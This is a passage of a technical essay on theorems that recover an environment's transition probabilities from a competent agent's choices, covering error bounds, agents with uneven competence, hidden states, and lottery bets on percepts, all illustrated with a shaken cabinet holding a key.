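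With these goals, the error is at most a constant times log n / n. This holds for optimal agents at depth 2n + 1, and for agents with δ below 1/2 at depth 6n + 1. Ignoring constants, at n = 10,000 this rate is about 0.0009, compared with 0.01 for the original theorem's 1/√n rate. The improvement is mainly for agents with fixed regret, because the original theorem's error for nearly optimal agents is already on the order of δ/√n + 1/n.

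There may be little room for further improvement. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that no method based only on the agent's policy can guarantee, in general, an error that shrinks faster than 1/n. An example makes this plausible. If p is 0.5 but the agent acts as if it were 0.5005, its probability of success on any goal about the results of 100 attempts is less than 19% below the best possible. An agent with δ = 0.2 may therefore be using either value, and its choices need not show which.

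### Uneven competence

Real agents are unlikely to have the same small δ for every goal. Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on runs of random actions. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities. Its average error was low and fell roughly as one over the square root of the depth the agents could handle.

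*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a bound for this situation that depends only on average regret and allows randomising. One term of the bound shrinks as 1/√n, but the other is larger than the average regret however large n is, so if the average regret is 0.2, the bound can never guarantee an average error below 0.2. The worst-case condition is more demanding, but it rules out agents that concentrate all their mistakes on a few transitions.

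*World Models in Pieces* shows that if an agent doesn't meet the standard for all the relevant goals, an observer can construct a wrong model of the environment under which the same policy looks competent. Even an optimal agent's behavior may not reveal rare transitions. If the success probability p is 0.001, 100 attempts all fail with probability 0.90, so the agent starts gently even for k = 0, just as it would if success were impossible.

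An agent with only one goal reveals far less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an observer who initially treats all possible transition probabilities as equally likely, then learns which memoryless policy is optimal for a given reward. With 20 states and 5 actions, the observer gains 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits, which is enough to specify one of the five actions for each state. A full description of the environment requires 1,900 separate probabilities.

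### An agent that sees nothing

Cifuentes then allows the environment's states to be hidden from the agent. The goals still refer to the true states, but the agent receives only percepts, which may be the same in every state. The error bound for randomising agents doesn't change.

If the cabinet has wooden fronts, the agent doesn't know where the key is, so it can't tell which of its gentle shakes count as attempts. But it can keep choosing at random between gentle and hard shakes forever. The key will keep returning to the right drawer, and the agent will sometimes shake gently while the key is there, so with probability 1 the agent eventually makes all n attempts. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, whether or not the agent knows it is making one. The number of successes therefore has the same distribution as it does with glass fronts, and the agent's first shake is still a bet on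 p.

Random shaking is optimal after the first choice because the goals have no deadline. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold with a time penalty. In the cabinet, every success moves the key to the left, and the agent must return it to the right before the next attempt, so runs with many successes tend to take longer. An agent facing a time penalty might bet on few successes even when many were somewhat more likely. Its switching point would then depend on how quickly the key returns as well as on p, and the same problem would arise behind glass.

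Cifuentes's proof uses a randomising policy, because a deterministic memoryless policy may never reach the goal if some states look alike. An agent with perfect recall can instead follow an infinite list of actions drawn at random in advance. Its policy is then deterministic, so the smaller error bound for deterministic agents should also hold when states are hidden.

In the original proof, observation lets the agent recognise the state in which it has to make the next attempt and follow a direct route back to it. The observer infers p from the agent's choice using only how likely each alternative is to succeed. For these goals, an agent that wanders without observing its state can do as well as one that observes it, so full observation simplifies the proof but isn't necessary for the result.

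Observation matters more for how an agent could become competent. Suppose p is either 0.3 or 0.7, and an agent behind wood doesn't know which. Its percepts are the same in both cases, so it must start hard with the same probability in both. If n is 100 and k is 50, starting hard is almost certain to succeed when p is 0.7 and almost certain to fail when p is 0.3. In at least one case, the agent succeeds no more than about half as often as it could, so δ can't be much below 1/2. An agent behind glass could estimate p by counting successes, but an agent behind wood that meets the theorem's condition must have got its information from somewhere else, such as its designer.

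### Goals about percepts

Cifuentes calls the result for hidden states somewhat counterintuitive because it implies that an optimal agent knows the transition probabilities even if all states look the same to it. Because the goals refer to true states, the agent can also achieve a goal without knowing that it has. The result fails if goals refer to percepts instead. If every shake of the wooden cabinet produces the same rattle, the best policy for any goal about rattles is the same for every p, so an observer can't infer p from the agent's choices. Cifuentes leaves open which transition probabilities an observer could recover from such goals in other environments.

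Nayebi considers an agent that must predict its percepts. In each test, the agent bets on whether a fixed list of actions will produce one of a given set of percept sequences. A good agent bets on the more likely side, so a single bet shows only whether the probability is above or below 1/2. The bets in the earlier goals concerned many independent attempts, so the observer could use them to estimate the probability precisely, but a hidden state may rule out independent attempts.

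Nayebi proves that even optimal bets need not reveal how likely each percept is, using an environment like this one. The key is stuck in one of the wooden drawers, and the agent's next action, whatever it is, opens both drawers permanently. Every later percept then repeats the first. An agent that assigns probability 0.6 to the key being on the left makes the same bets as one that assigns 0.9.

The observer can solve this by offering a lottery with a known probability λ as the alternative. The original cabinet already includes such a choice, since the agent can open a drawer or decline and take 0.6. By repeating the offer for K evenly spaced values of λ, the observer can find where the agent begins to prefer the lottery. Nayebi proves that the mean squared error of the resulting estimates is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). With ten values of λ, the typical error is at most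 0.05 for an optimal agent and 0.15 for an agent with an average regret of 0.01. These estimates are of the probabilities of future percepts, and they need not determine the transitions between hidden states, because different transitions can produce the same percepts.

Such bets also show what an agent has to remember. Suppose the key is in the left drawer with probability 0.75 if the cabinet clicked after the last shake and 0.25 if it didn't, and the agent has to bet on whether the key is in that drawer before opening it. If it has forgotten whether there was a click, it must bet the same way in both cases, and its average regret over the two is at least 1/3. Nayebi generalizes this to a lower bound on the regret of agents that fail to distinguish such histories. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) likewise considers agents that observe only their own run, so any information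 they have about the environment must be in their memory. If the drawers had glass fronts, the agent could forget the click without doing any worse, because it would see whether the key was there before it had to bet.
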